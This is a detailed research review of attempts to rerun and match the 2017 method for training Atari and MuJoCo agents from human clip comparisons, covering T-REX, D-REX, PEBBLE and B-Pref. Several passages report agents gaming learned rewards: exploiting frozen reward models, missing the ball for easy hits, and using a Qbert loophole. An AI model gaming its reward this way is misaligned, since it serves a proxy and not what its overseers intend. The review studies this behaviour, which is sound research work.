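Rahtz's third task used human comparisons to train an agent to stay alongside other cars in Enduro, as in June. He set a time limit so that the game ended before the weather changed, because changes in the background had confused the June agent. A person first spent about an hour making 500 comparisons of random driving. The reward model trained on these for half an hour, and the agent then practised for another hour while the person made more comparisons. The agent learned the behaviour, but on an easier version of the game than in June.

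Rahtz himself raised a doubt about this result. In Enduro, the person ends up comparing clips from nearly every position the car can have on the road, so the reward model may have memorised which positions were good, without needing a deep network's ability to generalise to new situations.

### Faults that the reward model's accuracy did not reveal

For a couple of months, training failed and Rahtz couldn't find out why. He had normalized the pixel values of the game's images for the policy but forgotten to do so for the reward model, and the predicted rewards were also scaled incorrectly. The reward model still predicted the answers to the comparisons well, so nothing suggested that it was the cause.

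He found the problem almost by accident, after noticing that training on the dot task worked much better when the input was the difference between successive frames. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the unchanging background, which suggested that the scale of the pixel values was the cause.

Rahtz left a second problem, with dropout, unexplained. His program passes both clips in a pair through the same network, so dropout should switch off the same outputs for each. During a final clean-up, he found that the program was switching off different outputs for the two clips. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the reward model was just as accurate as before.

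A reward model can therefore predict people's answers well and still be useless for training an agent. Ibarz and colleagues found the opposite case in their 2018 follow-up. Of their nine games, Enduro seemed to have the worst reward model, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible value, yet the agent learned to play well. Two nearly identical clips of Enduro can differ by a point, and the reward model didn't learn such small differences. But it did learn large ones, such as crashes, which was enough to train the agent.

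### Eight months and $850

Rahtz had planned for three months, which he thought was pessimistic. Most of the extra work went into debugging. Getting the method to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

Rahtz spent about $850 on rented computers and also used his university's cluster for free. Christiano and colleagues had estimated in June that the computing for one Atari run cost $25, so $850 would have paid for 34 runs. But their estimate was for a successful run with code that already worked, whereas Rahtz also had to pay for the failures.

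Much of the cost came from having to repeat runs with different random seeds. Near the end of the project, he could no longer get the dot task, the simplest of the three, to work. He restarted three copies of a run that had originally succeeded, and only one succeeded again. Henderson and colleagues had warned about this kind of instability in September 2017.

If a setting works one time in three, a researcher who tries it five times has an 87% chance of at least one success to show, while someone who reruns it once has a 67% chance of failing. One good video is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable, and one failed rerun is weak evidence that it doesn't work.

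### Which parts of the method were necessary?

Rahtz left out several parts of the June method and reached his three goals anyway. Ibarz and colleagues left out fewer.

| Part of the June method | Rahtz | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three reward models, with clips chosen by their disagreement | One model, random clips | One model, random clips |
| ℓ2 penalty that adjusts during training | Left out | Kept |
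| Dropout and batch normalisation (which keeps a layer's outputs on a standard scale) | Dropout only | Both |
| Falling rate of questions | Constant rate | Kept |
| Assumption that 10% of answers are random | Left out | Kept |

The evidence is strongest for dropping the ensemble. In Rahtz's early experiments, choosing clips at random seemed to give a higher chance of success than choosing them with the ensemble, and the laboratories' own experiments also gave little reason to keep it.

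The only evidence on the other parts comes from Rahtz's own tasks. Pong is one of the easiest games for this method, so protection against memorising may not matter much there. The synthetic labels he used on two of the three tasks contained no mistakes, so the 10% assumption was hardly needed on those tasks.

Rahtz omitted that assumption because he couldn't see a way to implement it that would affect training, not because he had tested it and found it useless. The assumption does affect training, by limiting the influence of mistaken answers. His Enduro result shows only that one person's comparisons can be good enough without it.

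Rahtz also noticed that in Pong, the predicted reward seemed to rise a little whenever the agent hit the ball, even though the synthetic labels depended only on points. This fits the explanation Christiano and colleagues had offered for the strangest June result, in which agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward. Rahtz based this observation on watching a graph and didn't test whether the effect helped the agent.

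### The laboratories return to Atari

In November 2018, Ibarz and colleagues published results on nine Atari games, six of them from the June 2017 paper. They left out SpaceInvaders because they had no human demonstrations of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent rarely finds the rewards in these games by chance.

Leike, Legg and Amodei, three of the six people DeepMind (2017) named as collaborators on the June work, also co-wrote this follow-up, so it wasn't independent. It did change the learning algorithm, from a policy gradient method to one based on DQN.

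The schedule was also simpler than in June. The reward model stayed fixed while the agent took 100,000 steps, then trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Human annotators answered a batch of questions about every six hours. The method therefore doesn't require a person to answer continuously while the agent practises.

One set of experiments used comparisons alone, with synthetic labels and three runs for each setting. Ibarz and colleagues printed rounded scores beside those of the June agents, which the June paper had shown only as curves:

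| Game | 2018, 3,400 labels | June 2017, 3,300 labels | 2018, 6,800 labels | June 2017, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 7,800 | 5,000 | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Pong is the clearest confirmation, since 21 is the highest possible score. Seaquest scores were also about the same. The new agents did better on Breakout and far better on Enduro, but scored less than half as much on BeamRider. They did worse with 6,800 labels than with 3,400 on BeamRider and Qbert, possibly because of noise.

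Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences from the June 2017 results to the learning algorithm. That is plausible, but they had also dropped the ensemble and added random noise to the reward model's inputs, among other changes, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the BeamRider score.

In one of the most striking June results, only human labels taught an agent to play Enduro. Synthetic labels were enough for the DQN-based agent, so human labels weren't necessary for learning the game from comparisons. They may still have helped the June agent by making up for a weakness in its learning algorithm.

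On Seaquest, the comparison with the true reward depends heavily on the baseline. In the June experiments, agents trained on synthetic labels scored close to agents trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues used a stronger algorithm that also learned from demonstrations, and they reported 12,400 points with the true reward but only 500 with a learned reward. Their agents never learned to bring the submarine to the surface for air, whereas OpenAI had reported that the June reward model learned to assign value to oxygen.

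They give two reasons for this failure. First, the penalty for the end of a game was small, and an agent that didn't surface made up for it by having more time to shoot enemies. Second, comparisons convey little about the size of a reward. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label when it loses to one worth 11 as when it loses to one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to link the values in between. In Seaquest, it didn't learn how much more the agent earns by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting.

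### What demonstrations added

In the main experiments, the agent first imitated recorded demonstrations by an expert player and then learned from comparisons. The demonstrations made a large difference in four games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because their clips almost never contained anything worth preferring. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labeled comparisons did better than one with 6,800 labeled comparisons and no demonstrations.

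Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and a fifth of them, usually a single game, gave much of the benefit. Ibarz and colleagues counted 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each, which agrees with the pace of the June contractors. At that rate, 6,800 labels take about nine hours.

The recordings also provided labels without extra work for the annotator. For each clip in the first batch of comparisons, the program picked a random clip from the expert's play and recorded the expert's as better, which raised the number of initial comparisons from 500 to 1,500. The added labels helped in the three games where rewards are hard to find, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert averaged only 38 points and never used the best strategy of sending the ball behind the wall.

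Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues also claim superhuman performance on Pong and Enduro, by which they mean better than their expert, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

### Human answers and reward hacking in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues had people label clips only in experiments that also used demonstrations, so they didn't repeat the June test of human comparisons alone. They did one run for each setting in these experiments. Human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

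The agent failed in Pong and Breakout because the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, it became passive because the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death.

Ibarz and colleagues found that the annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. This is the best available check on the June method's assumption that one answer in ten is random. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the assumption implies that 5% of answers are careless mistakes, which is at the low end of the observed range. In most games, mistakes at this rate made little difference.

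Ibarz and colleagues found that new agents exploited finished reward models, which they call reward hacking, but the problem persisted only when the reward model no longer received new labels. During normal training, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but the exploit then appeared in the clips and the annotator could mark it down. This supports the June paper's conclusion that feedback should continue throughout training, but it doesn't repeat the June experiment. The frozen reward models had learned from a complete training run, whereas all the labels in the June experiment were for an untrained agent's behavior.

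### Later code, but few new results

In spring 2020, Cody Wild reorganised Rahtz's code for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Her version works with any task that provides images and with a wider range of learning algorithms, and it can start from a partly trained agent. These changes made the method easier to use, but her version leaves out the same parts of the June method as Rahtz's and comes with no new scores, so it didn't test the method again.

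Researchers connected with the same centre also develop imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning code. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* lists the June method as a new algorithm in version 0.3.0. Later versions added ensembles and the option to choose clips by disagreement among the ensemble's models. The library is meant to give other researchers reliable baselines. In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) warn that a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

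Their table of results covers only four of the seven algorithms and omits the June method, although they write in the abstract that the implementations "have been benchmarked against previous results". The five test robots (Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker) were all among the eight in the June paper, so these tests would have been an obvious place to check the June method.

The gap remained in later versions. taufeeque9 (2023) wrote in *Add scripts and configs for hyperparameter tuning*, a code change merged that October, that preference comparisons "still needs to be tuned on all of the environments". The *Benchmark Summary* for imitation still lists scores for the same four algorithms. The Atari example in imitation, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, trains only briefly to save time.

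Missing scores matter because a correct implementation can still perform badly. In 2022 the library's version of AIRL, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations, scored −110 on Ant, while the expert it was meant to imitate scored 2,408. On the later benchmark page, which uses a newer version of the task, AIRL averaged 98% of the expert's level. Without published scores for the library's version of the June method, researchers who use it as a baseline can't tell whether it performs well or badly.

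The software consultancy AE Studio tested a new implementation on comparisons made by people, in *DIY RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the later name for this family of methods.) The developers wanted one person to be able to run the whole process and stop at any time, so the program alternates between labelling, reward-model training and the agent's practice, and pauses whenever the person is away.

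Cart Pole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, took less than 30 minutes. After one round of training the cart kept the pole up but drifted left, and after a second it hardly drifted. The agent did less well on two Atari games. In Donkey Kong, it got stuck on the way to the first ladder. In Pong, it kept the paddle in the lower half of the screen and lost every point in which the ball came through the upper half.

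AE Studio's developers believe longer training would probably have solved these problems, but they stopped because the code was for teaching. Their Pong agent failed to reproduce the June score, but this is weak evidence against the method, since Rahtz's and Ibarz's agents did well at the same game with synthetic labels.

### The June claims and the reruns

The June paper's most consistent results came from its robot experiments, but these reruns hardly tested them. Only RL-Teacher used MuJoCo robots, and its documented check against a true reward covers one of the paper's eight robot tasks. None of the reruns tested whether people who don't know the algorithm can train a robot with 700 comparisons. Other groups later reimplemented the method on MuJoCo robots as a baseline for their own methods.

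The table leaves out Wild's code and the imitation library because neither came with scores for the June method.

| | RL-Teacher | Rahtz | Ibarz and colleagues | *DIY RLHF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the June authors | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labels | Synthetic and human | Synthetic for the dot and Pong, human for Enduro | Mostly synthetic; human only with demonstrations | Human |
| **June claim** | | | | |
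| 700 synthetic labels nearly equal the true reward on eight robots | Partly confirmed: Hopper only, with 1,400 labels | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| On the robots, 700 labels from a person who doesn't know the algorithm are worth at least half as many synthetic ones | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| 1,400 synthetic labels slightly beat the true reward on the robots | Not confirmed: one Hopper test without scores | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |
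| Synthetic labels reach or approach the true-reward score on four Atari games and bring progress on two more | Not attempted | Partly confirmed: Pong | Partly confirmed: Pong, and progress on Breakout | Not attempted |
| 5,500 human labels do about as well as 3,300 to 5,500 synthetic ones on most Atari games, but fail on Qbert | Not attempted | Not attempted | Partly confirmed: similar on most games, but with demonstrations | Failed on Pong, with little training |
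| Human labels beat synthetic ones on Ant, and the true reward on Enduro | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted as stated; human labels no better than synthetic on Enduro | Not attempted |
| About an hour of comparisons teaches a behaviour without a programmed score | Partly confirmed: backflip and other tricks, in selected videos | Partly confirmed: easier Enduro, about two hours | Not attempted | Partly confirmed: keeping a cart centred |
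| Agents do much worse if all labels come from the start | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted; related test with frozen reward models | Not attempted |
| On the robots, clips teach more than single frames, and comparisons more than scores | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted | Not attempted |

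## When did other groups first match the results on Atari and MuJoCo?

The earliest strong candidate is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which dates from April 2019, 22 months after the June paper. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), from the University of Texas at Austin and the company Preferred Networks, presented it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They trained agents on all seven Atari games from the June paper and three of its eight robots. The agents beat the June scores on three games and did much worse on two. Only one robot matched the results of training on the true reward.

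### Conditions for a match

This section counts a result as a match if a group that shares no author with the June paper achieved an equal or better true reward on the same task, using comparable feedback. Feedback is comparable if a person or a synthetic judge compares or ranks behaviour.

True rewards on the robot tasks are hard to compare because the June paper gives only curves, measured on modified tasks. The practical test is therefore whether a later agent gets as close to a true-reward baseline as the June agents did. For Atari, Ibarz and colleagues printed rounded June scores in 2018, so direct comparison is possible except on SpaceInvaders.

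None of the 2017 and 2018 results covered so far counts as a match by another group. The 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues shares authors with the June paper, and Rahtz reran the June method. Deep TAMER was tested on Bowling, which is not one of the June paper's games, and the Berkeley group trained no policy in its Swimmer test.

Brown and colleagues review other groups' earlier work on learning from demonstrations. In 2018, Tucker, Gleave and Russell found that the leading methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations failed on Atari games, even with nearly optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. The same year, Aytar and colleagues trained agents from videos of expert play, but on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, none of which is one of the June games. Hester and colleagues combined demonstrations with the game's own score, so their method doesn't count.

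The researchers who reviewed the literature were claiming a first themselves, so their search wasn't neutral and may have missed an obscure earlier match. They also claim to be the first to beat the demonstrator in tasks as complex as Atari without the true reward or continuous human supervision, which is different from being the first to match the Atari and MuJoCo results.

### How T-REX turns a ranking into labels

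T-REX starts from a few recorded runs, called demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. In the Atari experiments, these were 12 complete games. A ranking of 12 games contains 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 comparisons, one for each pair, which is very little data for a neural network that reads images. The program therefore makes many labels out of each comparison:

1. It picks two of the games at random.
2. It cuts a clip from each, both of the same length, between 50 and 100 observations.
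3. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as the better one.

The program repeats this until it has 6,000 labelled pairs of clips, or about 91 for every comparison of whole games. It then fits a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry formula and loss as the June method.

Many of the labels are wrong. For example, the clip from the better of two Seaquest games may show the submarine sinking, while the clip from the worse game shows it hitting an enemy. The method relies on good moments being more common in good games, so that the errors average out over thousands of pairs.

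The clip from the better game also has to start at least as late as the other clip. This rule prevents comparisons between the end of a bad game and the beginning of a good one, and it encourages the reward model to predict more reward as a game progresses. It worked better than choosing clips at random. It also builds in the assumption that getting further is good, a hint the June agents never had.

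An agent trained this way scored no points on Enduro. The researchers instead used 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games for Enduro, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

Once the reward model is finished, it stays fixed while PPO (proximal policy optimization), a newer policy gradient algorithm, uses it to train a policy for 50 million frames. Nobody answers any questions during this training.

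### Scores on the seven shared games

The 12 games came from an agent at successive stages of training on the game's own score, and that score also determined their ranking. The final agent never received the score, but the recordings contained some competent play only because another agent had trained on it. The June agents had to discover good play themselves.

The recordings were poor, though. The best Breakout game scored 32 points and the best Pong game ended in a loss by six.

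| Game | June 2017, 5,500 synthetic labels | Best of T-REX's 12 games | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 20 | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 0 | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Pong | 20 | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| SpaceInvaders | Not printed | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

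With rankings by true score, T-REX did far better than the June method on Breakout, Enduro and Qbert, and far worse on BeamRider and Pong. The comparison in the table slightly favors T-REX, because Brown and colleagues report the best of three training runs, while the June curves are averages of three.

The Qbert score is weak evidence of the reward model's quality. When the researchers compared the model's predictions with the true scores of other recorded games, they found poor agreement. The agent had found a repeatable way to collect points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the pyramid, which none of the 12 games showed. Without Qbert, T-REX clearly beat the June scores on only two of the seven games.

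T-REX also scored higher than the 2018 follow-up's agents on Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest, although those agents were trained with 3,400 comparisons and with demonstrations that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's.

### Rankings by people

The last column of the table comes from a test with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched two of the 12 games side by side and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair, kept the most common one, and dropped pairs with no clear winner. This left 54 to 59 labels per Atari title.

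The workers' labels were often wrong, agreeing with the true scores on only 63% of pairs in BeamRider and 88% in Breakout even after the vote. The main text gives 63% to 88% as the full range, but the appendix lists 58.6% for Enduro, barely better than chance. The agents still beat the best recorded demonstration in five of the eight games. In Hero, T-REX scored almost nothing with either ranking.

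This result is most relevant to the June experiments with people. With human rankings, T-REX did well on Qbert, where the June agents had learned little from human comparisons, and on Breakout, where DeepMind had said that its system failed. T-REX did not do well on Enduro. People's comparisons had worked there in June because they rewarded any progress towards passing a car, but the Mechanical Turk workers who supplied T-REX's rankings had to judge whole games by weak players and could hardly tell them apart.

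Using 66 comparisons instead of 5,500 saves less human effort than it appears to, because each of the 66 covers a whole game rather than a clip. Christiano and colleagues report that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on whole runs, in less than ten times the human time. Comparing whole runs therefore took more than ten times as long as comparing clips. If that also holds for Atari games, 66 comparisons of whole games take longer than 660 comparisons of clips. With six answers per pair, they take as long as at least 3,960 clip comparisons, not far below the 5,500 in a June run.

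The BeamRider result is suspicious because the agent did as well with people's poor ranking of the games as with a perfect one, so its skill may not have come from the ranking. T-REX scales every predicted reward to between 0 and 1, so an agent always gains something by staying alive. The June researchers had removed this kind of clue by hiding the end of the game from the agent. A later experiment with T-REX's successor, D-REX, suggests that survival isn't the whole explanation, because agents that received +1 for every step did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

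T-REX also learned from games played by human novices, which were ranked by score rather than by people. It did far better than the best novice on Qbert, SpaceInvaders and Video Pinball but failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. None of the T-REX experiments combined human play with human rankings.

### Three of the eight robots

For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, saved it at 100 points during training, and recorded one run from each saved version. They gave T-REX only the worst of these runs, in two or three stages of increasing quality. The table shows how far the robots travelled. The last column compares T-REX with the best PPO agent trained on the true reward.

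| Robot | Runs ranked (comparisons implied) | Distance of best run | T-REX's distance | Share of true-reward distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9 (36) | 3.7 | 15.1 | 95% |
| Hopper | 12 (66) | 5.4 | 10.1 | 63% |
| Hopper | 18 (153) | 8.0 | 15.8 | 99% |
| Half-Cheetah | 9 (36) | 12.5 | 46.9 | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah | 12 (66) | 45.0 | 61.6 | 31% |
| Half-Cheetah | 24 (276) | 89.9 | 143.4 | 72% |
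| Ant | 12 (66) | 1.6 | 4.9 | 3% |
| Ant | 40 (780) | 54.6 | 7.3 | 4% |

T-REX matched the June result on Hopper. The June agents came close to the true-reward baseline with 700 synthetic labels, and T-REX did the same with a ranking that implies 153 comparisons, and even with one that implies 36. But the T-REX result isn't reliable, because performance dropped to 63% in the middle stage even though the 12 runs in that stage were better than the nine that had worked.

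The agent falls short of the June result on Half-Cheetah and fails on Ant. When it learned from the better set of Ant runs, it travelled less than a seventh as far as the best of those runs.

On the robots, T-REX also had some help that the June agents lacked, because its researchers added the benchmark's standard penalty for large torques to the learned reward, while the June team had removed it. The T-REX researchers checked that this penalty alone doesn't make a robot move forward. All the robot rankings came from the true reward or from the order in which the learning agent had produced the runs, so T-REX provides no evidence about people teaching robots.

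### Why did labels collected in advance work?

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported that agents did badly when all their labels came from the start of training, and concluded that people have to give feedback while the agent learns. T-REX uses only human data collected before the agent starts training, and it still worked on several tasks.

The number of labels can't explain this, because the reward model in the Atari version of the June test had 5,000 comparisons, against 66 for T-REX. But the June clips all came from an untrained agent, while T-REX's games came from an agent at 12 stages of its training. Comparing random players with each other mostly shows what bad outcomes look like, whereas comparing a beginner with a slightly better player also shows what improvement looks like. The reward model can sometimes extrapolate from that improvement. On Hopper, it extrapolated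 from runs of at most 3.7 units to a run of 15.1.

T-REX sometimes works even without the true ranking of the robot runs. When the researchers instead ranked the runs in the order the learning agent had produced them, T-REX did about as well in most stages. On Half-Cheetah, it reached 154.7, slightly further than with the true ranking.

This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly by giving the June method better clips in advance. T-REX also differs from the June method in its learning algorithm and its rule about later clips, and either might have contributed.

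The June warning still holds for some tasks. In Pong, T-REX's reward model learned to reward long games that neither side clearly wins, nearly the same failure the June team had seen with early labels. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises both T-REX and D-REX because a fixed reward can mislead an agent that reaches situations absent from the demonstrations. With T-REX, nobody watches the agent and marks such behaviour down.

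### D-REX: a ranking without a judge

Three months after T-REX, three of its four inventors introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). D-REX generates its own rankings, so nobody has to rank the demonstrations. It first trains a policy to copy a few unranked demonstrations, then runs that policy with varying shares of its actions replaced by random ones. It assumes that more randomness means worse behaviour, so it ranks a run with 25% random actions above one with 50%. It then applies T-REX to the ranked runs.

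The paper includes a theoretical reason why few comparisons can be enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. To remove x% of the possibilities, it takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random comparisons, so seven remove more than 99%. But comparisons between similar runs are not random, and many of them rule out the same weights.

D-REX beat its best demonstration on six of the seven games from the June paper and on both robots tested, Hopper and Half-Cheetah, though GAIL, an existing imitation method, did better on Hopper. On BeamRider, D-REX averaged 7,220, more than twice T-REX's score. On Qbert, it again scored very high, 22,544, by exploiting a known loophole. On Pong, it lost by an average of 9.5 points, although it had learned from a demonstration that won by 14.

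D-REX uses no human comparisons or rankings, so it is a parallel result rather than a reproduction. It shows that an agent can reach some of these scores without human judgment beyond the demonstrations, which makes the scores weaker evidence about learning from comparisons.

### PEBBLE: fewer questions through reuse

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), at Berkeley, returned in *PEBBLE* to the June 2017 setup, in which a teacher compares short clips while the agent learns. They made two changes to reduce the number of questions the teacher had to answer.

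An untrained robot mostly twitches on the ground, so early clips give a teacher little to compare. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps without any feedback. It rewards each state s by its distance from earlier ones:

r = log ‖s − sₖ‖,

where sₖ is the k-th nearest state among those the robot has visited. A state at distance 2 from that neighbour earns 0.69 and one at distance 0.5 earns −0.69, so the robot keeps trying new positions. The first questions then show it doing a variety of things.

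PEBBLE's other change is to recalculate every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. A2C and TRPO, the algorithms used in the June paper, learn from each piece of experience once and then discard it, which wastes data but protects the agent from outdated rewards. PEBBLE uses SAC (soft actor-critic), which stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. If the reward model once gave 0.9 to a forward fall and, after more comparisons, gives it −0.2, SAC would go on learning from the stored 0.9 unless it was recalculated. On a four-legged robot, recalculating rewards improved results considerably, and the initial exploration improved them further.

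With 1,400 synthetic labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward on three tasks: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and the four-legged robot. The results are averages of ten runs, so luck affects them less than the June curves. But they don't count as matching the June results, because the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics simulator but has its own robots and rewards.

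PEBBLE also learned six robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-world, such as opening a door or pressing a button. These took many more labels, from 2,500 to 50,000 depending on the task, all supplied by a program. At the June contractors' pace of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, a person would need between 42 and 69 hours to make 50,000 comparisons.

On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE's agent also learned more from comparisons of longer clips than from comparisons of single steps. Christiano and colleagues had reported the same result on their own robots in June 2017, but none of the reruns had tested it.

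### A weaker version of the June method

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own version of the June method, which they called Preference PPO. It kept the reward model and still chose clips by disagreement, but used PPO instead of TRPO. On the three walking and running tasks, Preference PPO couldn't match PPO trained on the true reward with up to 2,100 labels. The June paper had reported that its method nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 labels.

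This apparent failure to reproduce the June result is weak evidence against it, because both the tasks and the learning algorithm had changed. The list of settings also gives Preference PPO an entropy bonus of zero, although the entropy bonus was the only TRPO setting the June team had thought they needed to adjust.

PEBBLE's initial exploration improved Preference PPO on two of the three tasks, so part of the gap came from poor early clips.

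### Fifty comparisons for a backflip

In a few of the PEBBLE experiments, people made the comparisons. A Hopper robot learned to do a backflip from 50 comparisons, while the June 2017 paper used 900. Fifty comparisons would take at most about four minutes at the pace of that paper's contractors. Other robots learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons and to wave a chosen front leg from 200.

Of all the results here, the backflip most closely matches a June experiment in which people compared clips of a robot. The behaviour is the same, but it took one-eighteenth as many questions. The evidence has the same weaknesses as in June, since the trainers were the paper's authors and videos are the only record of success. The two Hoppers also come from different benchmarks, so one may be easier to flip.

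In another test, an agent trained on the walker's true reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the researchers taught it to use both. An agent can therefore score lower on the true reward and still do what people want, which comparing scores alone would not show.

Neither T-REX nor PEBBLE tested whether people could train a robot to a good score on a benchmark task, so neither matched the June result with 700 human comparisons.

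### What happens when the teacher makes mistakes?

A synthetic judge that always picks the clip with the higher reward is an easy teacher. In November 2021, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, proposed a benchmark with less perfect ones. Each simulated teacher has a single flaw:

- The *mistake* teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The *stochastic* teacher answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs.
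- The *myopic* teacher gives more weight to the end of a clip.
- The *skip* teacher refuses to compare two clips if both are bad.
- The *equal* teacher declares a tie if two clips are nearly the same.

The researchers tested PEBBLE and their PPO version of the June method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs each. This time they tuned both methods separately for every task and gave both the initial exploration. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, so its lead in the earlier paper wasn't only due to the baseline's weaker setup.

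Teachers' mistakes lowered the scores of both methods, often severely, but Lee and colleagues don't report that the mistakes changed which method scored higher. Skipping bad pairs or declaring ties did no such harm, and on the four-legged robot, teachers who did so were more useful than one who always picked a winner.

A 10% error rate is realistic, since the annotators in the 2018 follow-up mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. But in those Atari experiments, errors at this rate made little difference in most games. One possible reason is that the June method assumes one answer in ten is random, which limits the effect of any single mistake. The formula in *B-Pref* leaves this assumption out. The *B-Pref* researchers tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards, say, 95% instead of 100% for the chosen clip, and found that it didn't help. But smoothing isn't equivalent to the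 June adjustment. If the model scores one clip 10 higher than the other and the teacher mistakenly picks the lower-scoring one, smoothing of this strength still adds about 9.5 to the loss, compared with 3.0 under the June method.

T-REX had seemed more robust, tolerating up to about 15% wrong pairs on Hopper, but its test was milder. The researchers created the errors by swapping adjacent runs in the ranking, so most of the wrong pairs were runs of similar quality. The *mistake* teacher is equally likely to get a pair wrong however much the two differ in quality.

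*B-Pref* also used PEBBLE to test two of the June method's design choices. Choosing clips by the reward models' disagreement beat choosing them at random on the four-legged robot, though the PEBBLE paper had found no such gain on easier robots. Asking more questions early in training, as the June method did, brought no large gain over asking at a constant rate on most tasks.

### Dates and verdicts

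The months in both tables run from June 2017 to each paper's publication. The first table covers Atari.

| Result | Date | Months | June games covered | Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, ranked by true score | April 2019 | 22 | 7 of 7 | Synthetic, 66 comparisons of whole games | Partial match: higher on Breakout, Enduro and Qbert, much lower on BeamRider and Pong |
| T-REX, ranked by people | April 2019 | 22 | 7 of 7 | Human, 54 to 59 majority votes | Partial match: succeeds on Breakout and Qbert, fails on Enduro and Pong |
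| D-REX | July 2019 | 25 | 7 of 7 | None; demonstrations only | Parallel result |

The second table covers robots in the MuJoCo simulator.

| Result | Date | Months | June tasks covered | Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | April 2019 | 22 | 3 of 8 | Synthetic, 36 to 780 comparisons | Partial match: level with the true reward on Hopper only |
| D-REX | July 2019 | 25 | 2 of 8 | None; one demonstration per robot | Parallel result |
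| PEBBLE, tasks with a score | June 2021 | 48 | None; similar robots | Synthetic, 400 to 1,400 for walking and running, up to 50,000 for the arm | Parallel result |
| PEBBLE, backflip | June 2021 | 48 | The Hopper backflip | Human, 50 comparisons by the authors | Partial match, judged from video |
| *B-Pref* | November 2021 | 53 | None; similar robots | Synthetic, some with deliberate errors | Parallel result |

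## Would others have found the June 2017 method without reading the paper?

Somebody would very likely have found the method eventually, because its main ingredients were already published. How long that would have taken is unknown. Nobody else appears to have combined clip comparisons, a deep reward model and deep reinforcement learning before the June paper came out.

### Who had read whom?

The best candidate for independent work is the Berkeley method. Its paper came out in July 2017 but was due before the June method was announced, so the Berkeley group could not have taken the idea from the June paper. ConfIDent's *RSS 2017* (2022), an entry in a database of academic conferences, gives the submission deadline as 30 January 2017, 133 days before DeepMind's announcement. The entry wrongly puts the conference in June, while the proceedings page for Sadigh and colleagues gives July. But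 even if the deadline were also a month off, the Berkeley group would have submitted its paper more than three months before the announcement. The group could have added a citation before the proceedings appeared, but it needed a method and results by the deadline.

There is also no sign that the Berkeley paper influenced Christiano and colleagues, who don't cite it even in the version they revised in February 2023. They do cite a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, co-written by Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the Berkeley paper. The 2016 paper describes teaching a robot as a game in which the person and the robot both want to maximise the person's reward. Christiano and colleagues say their method could be seen as a special case in which the person's only move is to state a preference.

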